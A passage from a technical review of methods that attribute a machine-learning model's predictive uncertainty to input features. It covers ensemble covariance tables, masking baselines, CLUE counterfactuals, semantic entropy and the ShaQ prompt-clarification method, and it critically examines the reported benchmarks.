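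All three tasks have two labels, and the shortcut is less reliable with more than two. Suppose a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.51, 0.49 and 0, and deleting one word changes them to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The word lowers the predicted label's probability, but deleting it raises the entropy from 0.69 to 0.95. Even with two labels, the choice of words is unstable when the labels are almost equally probable. In the example with "great" and "boring", a tiny change in the logit would change both the predicted label and the word that the method marks as uncertain.

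A feature can support a prediction and still make it uncertain, as "good" does in the review of the western. Brown and Talbert (2022), in *Using Explainable AI to Measure Feature Contribution to Uncertainty*, applied attribution methods to epistemic uncertainty in neural networks. According to Schiller and colleagues, Brown and Talbert tested the results against negative attributions for the prediction, assuming that features that make a prediction uncertain should count against it. Schiller and colleagues give the counterexample of an exceptionally large house. Its size is a major reason for the predicted price, but it also makes the prediction uncertain because the training data contains few houses that large.

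Suppose the three models in an ensemble attribute €400,000, €600,000 and €800,000 of a house's price to its size. The uncertainty is in the spread of these attributions, which have a standard deviation of about €163,000. A search for negative attributions would miss it because all three are positive.

### Splitting an ensemble's variance among pairs of features

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) attributes this spread to input features. Let $y_m$ be the prediction of member $m$ in an ensemble of $M$ models, and let $R_{i,m}$ be the part of $y_m$ attributed to feature $i$. The method requires each member's attributions to add up to its prediction, so $y_m = \sum_i R_{i,m}$.

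1. Subtract the averages over the members, which gives $y_m - \bar y = \sum_i (R_{i,m} - \bar R_i)$.
2. Square both sides. The right-hand side becomes a sum over all pairs of features, $\sum_i \sum_j (R_{i,m} - \bar R_i)(R_{j,m} - \bar R_j)$.
3. Average over the members. The left-hand side is now the ensemble variance, and each term on the right is a covariance:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (y_m - \bar y)^2 = \sum_i \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_m(R_i, R_j).$$

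The result is a table with a row and a column for every feature. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one feature's attribution. Each off-diagonal entry shows whether the attributions of two features rise and fall together across ensemble members. Computing the table requires one ordinary explanation per member and no search over pairs of features, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the ensemble.

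For linear models without a constant term, the entry for features $i$ and $j$ is $\mathrm{Cov}_m(w_i, w_j)\,x_i x_j$, where $w_i$ is a member's weight for feature $i$. A feature therefore contributes nothing when it equals zero, and it contributes on its own only if its weight varies across members. When both features are positive, the pair adds uncertainty if members with a high weight for one also tend to have a high weight for the other.

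In practice, attributions may not satisfy the condition that they add up to the prediction. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a base value, which can differ between members, so their covariances add up to the variance of this difference. Including the base value in the table as an extra feature restores the equality. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a neural network's output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs, can assign part of the prediction to the network's constant terms, called biases, instead of the inputs. Comparing the sum of the table with the ensemble variance is a quick check of the equality.

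The table also explains only the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between members. If every member adds 2 for "great" and subtracts 2 for "boring", every covariance is zero, but the entropy is still 0.693. When the members agree that two words have opposing effects, an interaction term for the entropy is the right way to explain the uncertainty.

### The danger of reporting only the diagonal

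A table of pairs is hard to read, so Bley and colleagues propose two ways to reduce it to one number per feature. The first keeps only the diagonal. The second adds up each row, which gives each feature its own variance plus half the total contribution of every pair it belongs to. For linear members with a baseline of zero, the row sums equal the Shapley values of the ensemble variance.

The diagonal can report uncertainty that does not exist. Take three members that attribute these amounts to two features:

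| Member | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions are identical, so the ensemble variance is zero. But each feature's attribution has a variance of 2/3, so the table's diagonal sums to 4/3. The full table still sums to zero because the covariance between the features, −2/3, appears twice.

If the members are linear, each diagonal value shows how much they would disagree if that feature were the only one present. Deleting feature 2, for example, would leave predictions of 2, 1 and 0, with a variance of 2/3, but this is the variance for a different input. The row sums are zero for both features, which gives the correct total but hides the cancellation, as the Shapley values did for "great" and "boring".

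The diagonal can also add up to less than the ensemble variance. If the three members attribute (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−1, −1), their predictions are 2, 0 and −2, with a variance of 8/3. The diagonal again adds up to 4/3, half of the total. Variances are never negative, so the diagonal also cannot show that a feature reduces disagreement. Anyone who reports only the diagonal should at least state its sum next to the ensemble variance, and show the largest covariances if the two differ much.

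### Evidence for the covariance method

Bley and colleagues tested their method on seven regression datasets, including house prices, wine quality, bicycle hire and French electricity prices. For each dataset they trained an ensemble of ten neural networks, and separately a single network with ten random dropout patterns. They removed features from an input, starting with those a method had assigned the most uncertainty, and tracked the ensemble variance. The variance should fall quickly if the attribution is good, so a smaller area under the variance curve is better. They averaged each result over the 100 test inputs with the highest variance.

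The table gives the average area over the seven datasets. Besides LRP, it includes gradient × input, which multiplies each feature by the slope of the output, and integrated gradients, which averages the slopes along a line from a reference input.

| Method | Separately trained networks | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of LRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Covariance of LRP, row sums | 0.284 | 0.382 |
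| LRP on the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Covariance of gradient × input, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Sampled Shapley values of the variance | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients of the variance | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient × input on the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Covariance of gradient × input, row sums | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Gradients of the variance | 0.482 | 0.510 |

The diagonal of the LRP covariances had the best average in both tests, but it did not lead on every dataset. On kin8nm, one of the seven datasets, sampled Shapley values did better for separately trained networks, scoring 0.357 against 0.375 for the LRP diagonal. The researchers trained one ensemble per dataset, so it is unclear how much the smaller differences would change with new random seeds.

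The diagonal beats the row sums even though the row sums include more of the variance. Bley and colleagues suggest that this is because interactions are hard to assign to single features and become unreliable as the test removes more features and moves away from the original input. The result may also depend on the choice of test inputs. The benchmark used the 100 inputs with the highest ensemble variance, which are unlikely to include cases like the example with members A, B and C, where large attributions cancel out and the variance is low. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the diagonal is safe to use for ordinary inputs.

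Bley and colleagues trained ten networks on 2019 data to predict the next day's hourly electricity prices in Germany from past prices, renewable production and demand. They then examined three days in February 2020 when a storm caused very high wind power generation. High renewable production and low demand each contributed to the ensemble variance, and the off-diagonal entries also showed a strong interaction between them around midnight.

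This led the researchers to consider residual demand, which is demand minus renewable production. When it is low, operators of fossil-fuel plants have to cut their output, which is expensive, and some may prefer to sell electricity below cost. Over the whole of February, the ensemble variance tended to be higher when residual demand was lower. Separate attributions for each feature would have listed the two inputs without indicating that their difference mattered.

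The economic explanation is plausible, but the check is not independent, because the month includes the three days that suggested the hypothesis. Bley and colleagues also treat disagreement among the networks as a model of price volatility. The networks may instead have disagreed because the 2019 data contained few days with so much wind and so little demand. More data from such days would reduce that disagreement, even if prices stayed volatile. In a demonstration with photographs of faces, the researchers retrained an ensemble on features that had been missing from its training data, and the uncertainty attributed to those features fell.

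### Why sampling noise matters more for covariances

The covariance table counts run-to-run noise in LIME or sampled SHAP as disagreement between members. Suppose a word's true attribution is 0.10 in ten identical models, but each run of the explanation method has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The word's variance should be zero, but the expected variance of the ten estimates is 0.05² × 9/10 = 0.00225. Positive and negative errors do not cancel out, because the variance squares them. A noisy feature can therefore rank above one on which the models really disagree.

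Sampled SHAP can hide this problem, because the table can add up to the right total even when individual entries are wrong. If the software forces each set of attributions to add up correctly, the errors in each set cancel out across the features, and spurious negative covariances off the diagonal offset the spurious variances on it.

Another problem with LIME is that its coefficients and intercept add up to the linear model's estimate for the input, which can differ from the actual prediction, as it did in the fever and cough example. Using more copies won't fix this. The covariances then describe disagreement between the linear approximations. When Schiller and colleagues tested the method in 2026, LIME and sampled SHAP did worse than deterministic attributions on most measures.

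Using the same altered copies for every member removes the false disagreement between identical models. KernelSHAP also requires the same background rows, and LIME requires turning off the step that selects $K$ features, because it could choose different features for different members. The attributions are then the same linear function of each member's outputs, so any difference between members comes from the models. The entries are still estimates, and a different sample of copies could change them.

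These problems are not a reason to avoid applying LIME or SHAP directly to an uncertainty score. If the score is the ensemble variance, it is computed from the members' predictions for each perturbed copy of the input before any explanation noise arises, so sampling errors average out over more copies or seeds. Bley and colleagues applied sampled Shapley values this way in their benchmark. For separately trained networks, these were better on average than integrated gradients, but with dropout they were slightly worse.

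## Removing words and pixels, and clarifying prompts

LIME and SHAP run the model on inputs with parts missing, whichever uncertainty score they explain. Many of these inputs look unlike anything in the training data, and a model can be uncertain about them for that reason alone. The explanation then attributes this uncertainty to the removed features.

### How removal creates uncertainty

Suppose we give an ensemble a review that calls a film "mid", slang for mediocre, and its members disagree by 0.10 nats. Replacing "mid" with other words that fit the sentence lowers the disagreement to 0.02 on average, so the slang causes most of it. Replacing "film" with fitting words doesn't change the disagreement. If we instead replace words with a mask token, which was not in the members' training data, each mask adds 0.12 nats to their disagreement.

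| Word removed | Disagreement with fitting words | Disagreement with masks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "mid" | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| "film" | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.26 |

With fitting words, the Shapley values are +0.08 for "mid" and 0 for "film". With masks, they are −0.04 and −0.12. The sign for "mid" reverses, so a reader of the masked values would conclude that the slang makes the ensemble more certain.

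Masking still ranks the two words correctly, because each mask distorts the uncertainty by the same amount. If the distortion depends only on how many words are missing, SHAP's symmetry axiom gives every word an equal share of the total. For a classifier with two labels, the total cannot exceed 0.693 nats, so each share in a 231-word review is at most 0.003 nats. LIME with a narrow kernel relies on copies with very few words missing, so it attributes the full distortion from a single mask to each word, and that amount can exceed 0.003 nats.

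In real text, deleting an adjective often leaves a grammatical sentence, but deleting a verb usually doesn't. Verbs can therefore seem to make a model more certain even when they express no opinion, because removing them breaks the sentence.

Removing the opinion words from a review makes it ambiguous, so a good model's entropy should rise. The problem is the extra uncertainty caused by the odd form of the remaining text. One can check for it by removing words that should not matter, such as "the". If the score changes about as much as it does for the top-ranked words, the baseline is probably responsible.

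Unrealistic inputs can also make a model too certain. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) took handwritten digits that a network classified with high uncertainty and changed their pixels by one step in the direction that lowers entropy fastest. Entropy fell by 0.60 on average, but the resulting images looked like noise and were far from any training image. If removing a feature has this effect, the feature will seem to cause uncertainty when it doesn't.

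### Words, phrases, pixels and patches

A language model reads tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) scored each token of a prompt by its influence on the response. The prompt began with the label "Passage", which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct splits in two, and the fragment "age" got a negative score. The score was useful because changing the label to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer, but few readers could have worked out from the fragment "age" that changing the label would help.

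Removing whole words is clearer than removing individual tokens. The sum of the Shapley values of a word's tokens can differ from the value the word would get as a single unit.

Removing whole phrases keeps a negation together with what it negates, as in "not the best". Removing whole sentences usually leaves readable text, and a review has few enough sentences to calculate Shapley values exactly. But sentence-level values don't show which word is responsible, and they can hide a conflict within a sentence. In the earlier example with "great" and "boring", the entropy was the same with both words as with neither, so a sentence containing both would get a value of zero. A reasonable compromise is to start with sentences, then split those with large values or opposing words.

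Single pixels are usually too small to serve as features for images. Changing one of the 784 pixels in a digit barely moves the score, and its neighbours carry much of the same information. Patches have larger effects and need fewer model runs. However, LIME groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so one patch may cover a whole pen stroke, and the explanation can't show that only the end of the stroke is unclear. A grid of small squares avoids this but cuts across the edges of objects.

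### What to put in place of a removed feature

Every replacement has a cost.

| Replacement | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the word disappears) | Adds no strange symbols | Can break the grammar and shifts all later words |
| Mask token or flat colour | Keeps the length and layout, and needs one run per copy | The model may rarely have seen it |
| Blur | Keeps the colours and avoids hard edges | Leaves some information in place, and blurred objects can be ambiguous themselves |
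| Values drawn independently from data | Each value is realistic | The combination may be impossible |
| Values drawn to fit the remaining features | The whole copy is realistic | Needs a second model, whose errors enter the explanation |

Masks suit some models better than others. BERT's pretraining uses text with masked words, but fine-tuning a classifier on top of it usually doesn't, and SHAP may mask most of a review at once. In images, replacing pixels with a flat colour, such as black, doesn't change pixels that already have that colour, so their attribution is always zero.

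The last two rows of the table can give different answers even when every model is perfect. Suppose two features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the entropy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)$ plus a constant. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$, the entropy is 1 nat above average. Independent draws attribute 1 nat to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, while draws conditioned on the known feature attribute 1.25 to $x_1$ and −0.25 to $x_2$. The attribution to $x_2$ is negative because $x_1 = 2$ leads us to expect $x_2 = 1$, so learning that $x_2$ is only 0 lowers the expected entropy.

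Independent draws describe how the model's formula uses each feature, while fitted draws describe the information each feature carries about the score. Fitted draws can therefore give a non-zero value to a feature the model doesn't use, if it is correlated with one the model does use. Watson and colleagues leave the choice to the user and advise caution whenever the model has to handle unrealistic combinations.

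In the comparison of sampling methods mentioned earlier, Watson and colleagues tested KernelSHAP, which draws missing values independently, against four methods that take correlations into account: a distribution fitted by maximum likelihood, a copula (which estimates each feature's distribution separately and then joins them), reuse of actual data rows, and a method based on decision trees. The outcome was normally distributed. Its mean was a sum of the features with random signs, and its variance was the exponential of another such sum, so the true Shapley values follow from a simple formula. The researchers varied the sample size at a correlation of 0.5 in one test and the correlation with 2,000 samples in the other, running each test 50 times.

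The methods that model correlations tended to do better on correlated features, but the test favoured them because its value function averages over missing features given the known ones, while independent draws estimate a different quantity. A test on four simulated features also provides little evidence about text or images, where realistic replacements are much harder to generate.

For tables, independent draws are a sensible default if the features are only weakly correlated. For text and images, a good generative model is worth the effort when the score measures epistemic uncertainty, because such a score should react to unfamiliar inputs. Running the explanation with two different baselines is an easy precaution, and a feature whose attribution changes sign between them should not be reported as a cause of uncertainty.

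### Film reviews and handwritten digits

Watson and colleagues also applied their entropy attributions to text and images. They ran a BERT model on IMDB reviews and coloured the words of two high-entropy reviews. In one, the uncertainty centred on the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained". In the other, it came from several places, including "laughing and crying" and a passage where the reviewer wrote "liar liar" and then promised that the reader would love the film.

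For images, the researchers trained networks to tell apart digits that people often confuse: 1 and 7, 3 and 8, and 4 and 9. They explained the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the entropy separately, pixel by pixel. The upper loop of a 9 and the downward hook of a 7 reduced epistemic uncertainty, while the odd angle of an 8 and its small bottom loop increased it. Aleatoric attributions were more scattered. The researchers put this down to irreducible noise, but poor estimates would likely be scattered too.

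They compared these maps with ordinary SHAP maps for the true label. Pixels that supported the label tended to reduce epistemic uncertainty. The pattern was clearer with two digits than with all ten, where the entropy depends on ten probabilities.

The highlighted words and strokes are plausible, but the researchers judged them by eye. They didn't check whether rewriting the mixed sentence or enlarging the loop of the 8 would make the model more certain.

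### Generating an input on which the model would be certain

An attribution can mark the small loop of an 8, but it doesn't show what a clear 8 would look like. Antorán and colleagues developed Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), which shows this by looking for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model certain. It is unrelated to the fact-checking method in the previous section that has the same abbreviation.

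To keep the change realistic, CLUE uses a variational autoencoder (VAE). This is a pair of networks trained on the same kind of data: an encoder compresses an input to a short list of numbers $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an input $x_z$. CLUE starts from the encoding of the original input $x_0$ and adjusts $z$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = H(y \mid x_z) + d(x_z, x_0).$$

The first term is the model's uncertainty about the decoded input. The second is the distance from the original, which in the main experiments was a weighted sum of the absolute changes in the features. This distance favours changing only a few features. The search takes at most 35 steps and follows the slope of the uncertainty, so it needs a model whose slopes it can compute, which rules out ordinary decision trees but not neural networks.

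The explanation is the difference between $x_z$ and $x_0$. For a digit, it shows which strokes to add and erase. Starting the search from slightly different points can give different explanations. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, the model was uncertain about a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one prior conviction. It became certain when CLUE changed the charge to a misdemeanour and removed the conviction, and also when CLUE left those unchanged and changed her age group and sex. Both results describe the model's behaviour and are not advice to the woman.

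Antorán and colleagues compared CLUE with LIME and KernelSHAP on ten digits for which their network's predictions were uncertain. LIME used colour-based patches, KernelSHAP used a black image as its baseline, and each drew 1,000 samples. In some cases, the strokes that counted against a label were also those that CLUE would erase, but only CLUE's changes included adding strokes.

The comparison consists of pictures without scores, and LIME and KernelSHAP were used to explain the probabilities of the three most likely digits, not the entropy. The researchers object that both methods require choosing a label, which is awkward when several are equally likely, but explaining the entropy wouldn't require one. The baseline also accounts for part of the difference. If KernelSHAP filled missing pixels from other digits, an empty area could get a positive value for entropy. This would show that its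 emptiness makes the model uncertain, but not which stroke belongs there.

A larger experiment compared CLUE with the single step along the slope described earlier and with U-FIDO, which selects features to remove and fills them in with values that fit the rest. The researchers trained a separate generative model on real data and used it to generate all the data for the experiment, so they knew the true uncertainty of every input. They scored each method from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), combining how much it reduced uncertainty (or, for epistemic uncertainty, prediction error) with how much it changed the input.

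| Data | Uncertainty | CLUE | U-FIDO | Single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school results, 4 features | Epistemic | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Law-school results, 4 features | Aleatoric | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Digits, 784 pixels | Epistemic | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Digits, 784 pixels | Aleatoric | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

U-FIDO did better than CLUE with four features but worse with 784 pixels. Across all five datasets, each method led in four of the ten comparisons, so replacing features one by one remains a good option for small tables.

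In a user study, machine-learning students saw one uncertain input and one certain input, and predicted whether the model would be certain about a third. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had generated the certain input, 62% when a person had chosen it and 53% when it came from the single step. The advantage came almost entirely from cases where the model was certain, in which accuracy was 71% with CLUE and 38% with the human choices. The study did not include LIME or SHAP.

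CLUE's main weakness is its dependence on the VAE. A small VAE smooths away unusual details, so encoding and decoding a digit can make the model certain before the search has changed anything. The explanation then highlights whatever the VAE failed to reproduce. Comparing the model's uncertainty about the original with its uncertainty about the reconstruction before the search reveals the problem. CLUE also gives no numbers that add up to the uncertainty, so it complements an attribution but can't replace one when each feature's share matters.

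### Token entropy and semantic entropy

The uncertainty of a language model's response can be measured in at least two ways. Token entropy measures the spread of the model's probabilities for the next token, usually averaged over the response. Semantic entropy measures the spread over meanings. To compute it, one samples several responses to the prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the group sizes.

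Token entropy can be high when semantic entropy is low, and vice versa. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" half the time and "It is Paris" the other half. The first token has an entropy of 1 bit (0.693 nats), but the semantic entropy is zero. Now suppose every response is 100 tokens long and the model gives probability 1 to each token except one, where it picks one of two conclusions with equal probability. The average token entropy is only 0.01 bits, but the semantic entropy is 1 bit.

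This difference also affects attributions. Adding "answer in one word" to the question about France would remove the variation in wording, so the phrase would get a large negative value for token entropy and zero for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy is normally the better quantity to explain when the goal is to find which part of a prompt makes the answer uncertain.

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, measured token entropy and semantic entropy for small models on five benchmarks of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of dataset and model pair, whether or not the answers were right. On one question whose correct answer was B, a model with 0.5 billion parameters answered D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, which gave a semantic entropy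 of 1.922 bits.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. If "D" had a probability above 0.999, five samples would almost never contain four different letters. Token entropy and semantic entropy should be nearly equal for one-letter answers to the same prompt with the same sampling settings. The near-zero token entropies may therefore result from how the study measured them, so they are weak evidence that token entropy is useless for small models.

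With five sampled answers, semantic entropy can take only seven values, and the lowest above zero is 0.722 bits. A single unusual answer can therefore make the word that LIME or SHAP has just removed seem to have a large effect. Larger samples help, but sampling 20 answers for each of 1,000 altered prompts means generating 20,000 answers. Semantic entropy also misses consistent mistakes. Mudgal found that the model Gemma3-1B repeatedly gave the same wrong answers, so its semantic entropy was close to zero, which left almost no uncertainty to attribute to the input.

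### Clarifying ambiguous phrases instead of deleting them

Deleting part of a prompt is an especially poor way to find an ambiguity. A question about a man who walked into a bank doesn't become clearer without the word "bank". In May, *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) introduced ShaQ, a method that clarifies ambiguous phrases instead of deleting them. Each ambiguous phrase in the prompt is a player in the Shapley calculation, and the method adds a player by stating what that phrase means.

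ShaQ gives four roles to language models.

1. A localizer lists the phrases that have more than one plausible meaning.
2. A generator writes three possible clarifications of each phrase.
3. An answerer receives the prompt with one clarification of every phrase and gives five answers. It repeats this for every combination, so two phrases need 9 combinations and 45 answers.
4. A clusterer groups the whole pool of answers by meaning in one go, so that the groups are the same for every combination.

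The remaining steps are arithmetic. To find the distribution of answers when only some phrases are clear, ShaQ averages over the clarifications of the others. It then computes the value of each set of phrases $A$,

$$v(A) = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{c_A}\bigl[H(Y \mid x, c_A)\bigr],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $Y$ is the meaning of the answer and $c_A$ is a set of clarifications for the phrases in $A$. This is the average drop in entropy from clarifying those phrases, and it equals the mutual information between the clarifications and the answer. The entropy value functions of Watson and colleagues use the feature's actual value, but here nobody knows yet which meaning the user intended, so ShaQ averages over the possibilities. Lee and colleagues proved that a phrase's value computed in this way is never negative.

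In their main example, the question is whether a man in a suit who walked into the bank went there to make a deposit. The man may be a customer or a robber, and the bank may be a financial institution or a riverbank. Suppose each meaning is equally likely and the answer is "yes" only for a customer at a financial institution.

- With neither phrase clarified, "yes" has a probability of 1/4 and the entropy is 0.562 nats.
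- With one phrase clarified, the entropy is 0.693 half the time and 0 the other half, or 0.347 on average.
- With both clarified, it is 0.

Clarifying a phrase first therefore removes 0.216 nats of uncertainty, and clarifying it second removes 0.347. Each phrase gets the average, 0.281, and the two values add up to 0.562. The simpler leave-one-out method uses only the second figure, 0.347, for each phrase, so its values add up to 0.693, which is more than the uncertainty to be explained.

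ShaQ also assumes that the meaning of one phrase doesn't affect the meaning of another. It generates the clarifications of each phrase separately and gives every combination equal weight, even though in the example, a man who is a robber is unlikely to be at a riverbank. Mathematically, this implies that clarifying one phrase can never make another less valuable to clarify, but in real prompts, one clarification often settles two ambiguities. Lee and colleagues suggest adding a check that removes inconsistent combinations.

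A second consequence is that ShaQ's estimate can differ from the model's own uncertainty. ShaQ calculates $H(Y \mid x)$ by averaging the model's answers to clarified prompts, and never uses its answers to the original. A model that always assumes a financial institution and a customer would answer "yes" to the original every time, with an entropy of zero, but ShaQ would still report 0.562. ShaQ measures how much the answer depends on the meaning of the prompt, which is often what a user needs to know.

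### How well ShaQ detects ambiguity

Lee and colleagues tested ShaQ on two datasets. AmbigQA contains questions, some with several valid answers. AmbiEnt contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The right label for some pairs depends on how one reads them. Neither dataset marks which phrases cause the ambiguity, so the researchers could only test whether the total of ShaQ's scores over all phrases separates ambiguous inputs from clear ones. The table compares the AUROC of this total with that of ICE, an earlier method that clarifies the prompt as a whole.

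| Dataset | Model giving the answers | ShaQ | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | GPT-4 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| AmbigQA | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.636 | 0.646 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.642 | 0.634 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.648 | 0.617 |
| AmbiEnt | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.777 | 0.554 |
| AmbiEnt | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.720 | 0.507 |
| AmbiEnt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.765 | 0.513 |

ShaQ is clearly better on AmbiEnt. On AmbigQA the differences are small, and ICE scores highest in one of the four tests. Semantic entropy, which doesn't use clarifications, scored 0.572 on AmbigQA with GPT-4 and 0.576 on AmbiEnt with GPT-5.4-mini.

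Some of ShaQ's performance may come from the localizer alone. When the localizer finds no ambiguous phrase, there is no phrase-level uncertainty to add up, so this step already separates some clear inputs from ambiguous ones. But ShaQ also scored 0.801 on the AmbiEnt inputs where the localizer found at least two phrases, compared with 0.610 for the best method that doesn't attribute uncertainty to phrases.

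Leave-one-out did no better than chance on either dataset, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence that interactions between phrases matter. But the comparison doesn't isolate interactions. Leave-one-out and Shapley values are equal by definition when an input has only one ambiguous phrase. The paper describes estimating leave-one-out from new answers to partly clarified prompts, whereas ShaQ averages answers to fully clarified ones. This difference may explain much of the gap in performance.

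A further experiment tested whether the attributions help someone rewrite a question. A language model played the user and revised ambiguous AmbigQA questions using each method's output. With ShaQ, the average entropy of the answers fell from 0.375 to 0.337, with an average of 5.5 words changed. With semantic entropy, it fell to 0.342, with 6.5 words changed. With ICE, it rose to 0.439. ShaQ's lead over semantic entropy is tiny, and the averages are consistent with a test of only 33 questions. Lower entropy also doesn't prove that the revised question is the one the user meant to ask.

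Lee and colleagues also ran ShaQ on staged interviews between doctors and patients, one remark at a time. When a patient described phlegm as "pretty dark", ShaQ marked that description, and the doctor next asked whether there was blood in the phlegm. In another interview, ShaQ marked a remark that someone had first noticed a fever the day before, and the patient then explained that the fever had lasted several days. These are selected cases, and the paper doesn't report how often ShaQ marked harmless phrases or missed important ones.

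The attributions depend on all four helpers. If the localizer includes a phrase that isn't ambiguous, the calculation can correct the mistake, because clarifying the phrase won't change the answers and its value will be close to zero. This happened with "about two weeks" in one AmbiEnt example. But nothing corrects omissions, so an ambiguous phrase that the localizer misses gets no value, and neither does a meaning that the generator doesn't produce. Far-fetched meanings count as much as obvious ones. In the main tests, the same model filled every role, so its weaknesses affected each step.

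The number of answers ShaQ needs grows quickly with the number of phrases, from 135 for three phrases to 1,215 for five. The main AmbigQA experiments, including the methods used for comparison, took about 20,200 requests to GPT-4. However, ShaQ needs only the text of the answers, so it works with models that are available only through a company's interface.

### Averaging over every possible token

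The method of Shilpika and colleagues, also from May 2026, needs no helper models. It replaces a prompt token with every other token in the model's vocabulary, and weights each one by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. In effect, it is an exact version of drawing values to fit the remaining features. The score of the token at position $\mu$ is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_t B_\mu(t)\,P(r \mid p_{\mu \to t})},$$

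where $p$ is the prompt, $r$ is the response, $p_{\mu \to t}$ is the prompt with token $t$ at position $\mu$, and $B_\mu(t)$ is the probability of $t$ at that position given all the other prompt tokens. Language models predict only from left to right, so the method obtains $B_\mu$ with Bayes' rule, from the probability of $t$ after the preceding tokens and the probability of the following tokens after $t$.

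Suppose the response has a probability of 0.6 with the original token and 0.1 with any other token, and the original token has a weight of 0.2. The denominator is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20, so the score is log 3, or 1.10. A negative score means the response would be more probable, on average, if the token were unknown.

This score explains the probability of one particular response, not the model's uncertainty. A token that makes a response more probable doesn't necessarily make the model more certain overall. The weights could also be used to attribute uncertainty, by subtracting the weighted average entropy for the altered prompts from the entropy for the original, but Shilpika and colleagues didn't test this.

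They did report two kinds of entropy alongside their scores. Contextual entropy measures how many different tokens would fit at a given position in the prompt. For the word "police" in a story about a police officer, Llama also gave high probabilities to "customs" and "security", but the word's score was close to zero, so the choice hardly affected the response. Replacement entropy measures how much the response varies when plausible tokens replace the original. It tended to be higher for tokens with scores far from zero, which suggests that the scores identify the parts of a prompt that the response is sensitive to. Neither entropy measures the uncertainty of the model's answer to the original prompt.

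Shilpika and colleagues used deletion tests and similar measures to compare their scores with those from LIME, occlusion (which removes one token or group of tokens at a time) and three other methods. Their method was usually the best or close to it. The evidence comes from seven prompts and six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The deletion tests replaced tokens instead of removing them, and the method also defines importance by replacing tokens.

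Averaging over a whole vocabulary of 50,000 tokens means evaluating 1.5 million altered prompts for a 30-token prompt, and the researchers report run times of hours on a data-centre GPU. They propose keeping only the most probable tokens. The method also requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full. Because it replaces one token at a time, it can miss an ambiguity that spans several words, or one that the rest of the prompt preserves whichever token is replaced.

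## Testing whether an uncertainty attribution is right

For a real model, nobody knows the correct uncertainty attribution, so tests can expose particular faults but can't confirm that an attribution is right. Repeatability is the first thing to check, because testing it takes little effort and a ranking that changes from run to run makes every later result hard to interpret.

### Repeating the explanation with new seeds

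Run the explanation on the same input with, say, 20 random seeds, and measure how well the runs agree. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 when two runs put the features in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages it over all pairs of $R$ runs:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{a<b} \rho(\phi^{(a)}, \phi^{(b)}),$$

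where $\phi^{(a)}$ is the list of attributions from run $a$. Twenty runs give 190 pairs. If the ranking uses absolute values, a feature that moves between +0.05 and −0.05 can keep its rank, so the signs need a separate check.

Whether an attribution looks stable can depend on the measure used. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used KernelSHAP to explain each prediction five times, drawing a new sample of 100 background rows each time. On a credit dataset with ten features, the numerical distances between runs looked negligible compared with those between random attributions. But for one neural network, the top-ranked feature differed in 43% of pairs of runs.

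Runs can also agree on a wrong explanation. When Hwang and colleagues summarized the background data by cluster averages, the runs agreed much more closely. But on the credit data, the top three features then differed from those obtained with the full training data by more than the researchers' threshold in 78% to 90% of cases. The summary had changed the baseline, so SHAP was consistently estimating a different quantity.

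Changing an explanation's seed leaves the model unchanged. To test whether the explanation would change if the model were retrained, one can retrain the model or the whole ensemble and keep the explanation's seed fixed. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of retrained models. Over the full ranking, a linear model was the most stable, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree ensembles. For the top five features, the tree ensembles were the most stable, with overlaps of 0.80 and 0.76, while a neural network reached only 0.38. The top-five figures are the relevant ones for people who see only those features. A change after retraining isn't necessarily an error in the explanation, because the new model may be uncertain for different reasons.

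### Planting uncertainty in a known feature

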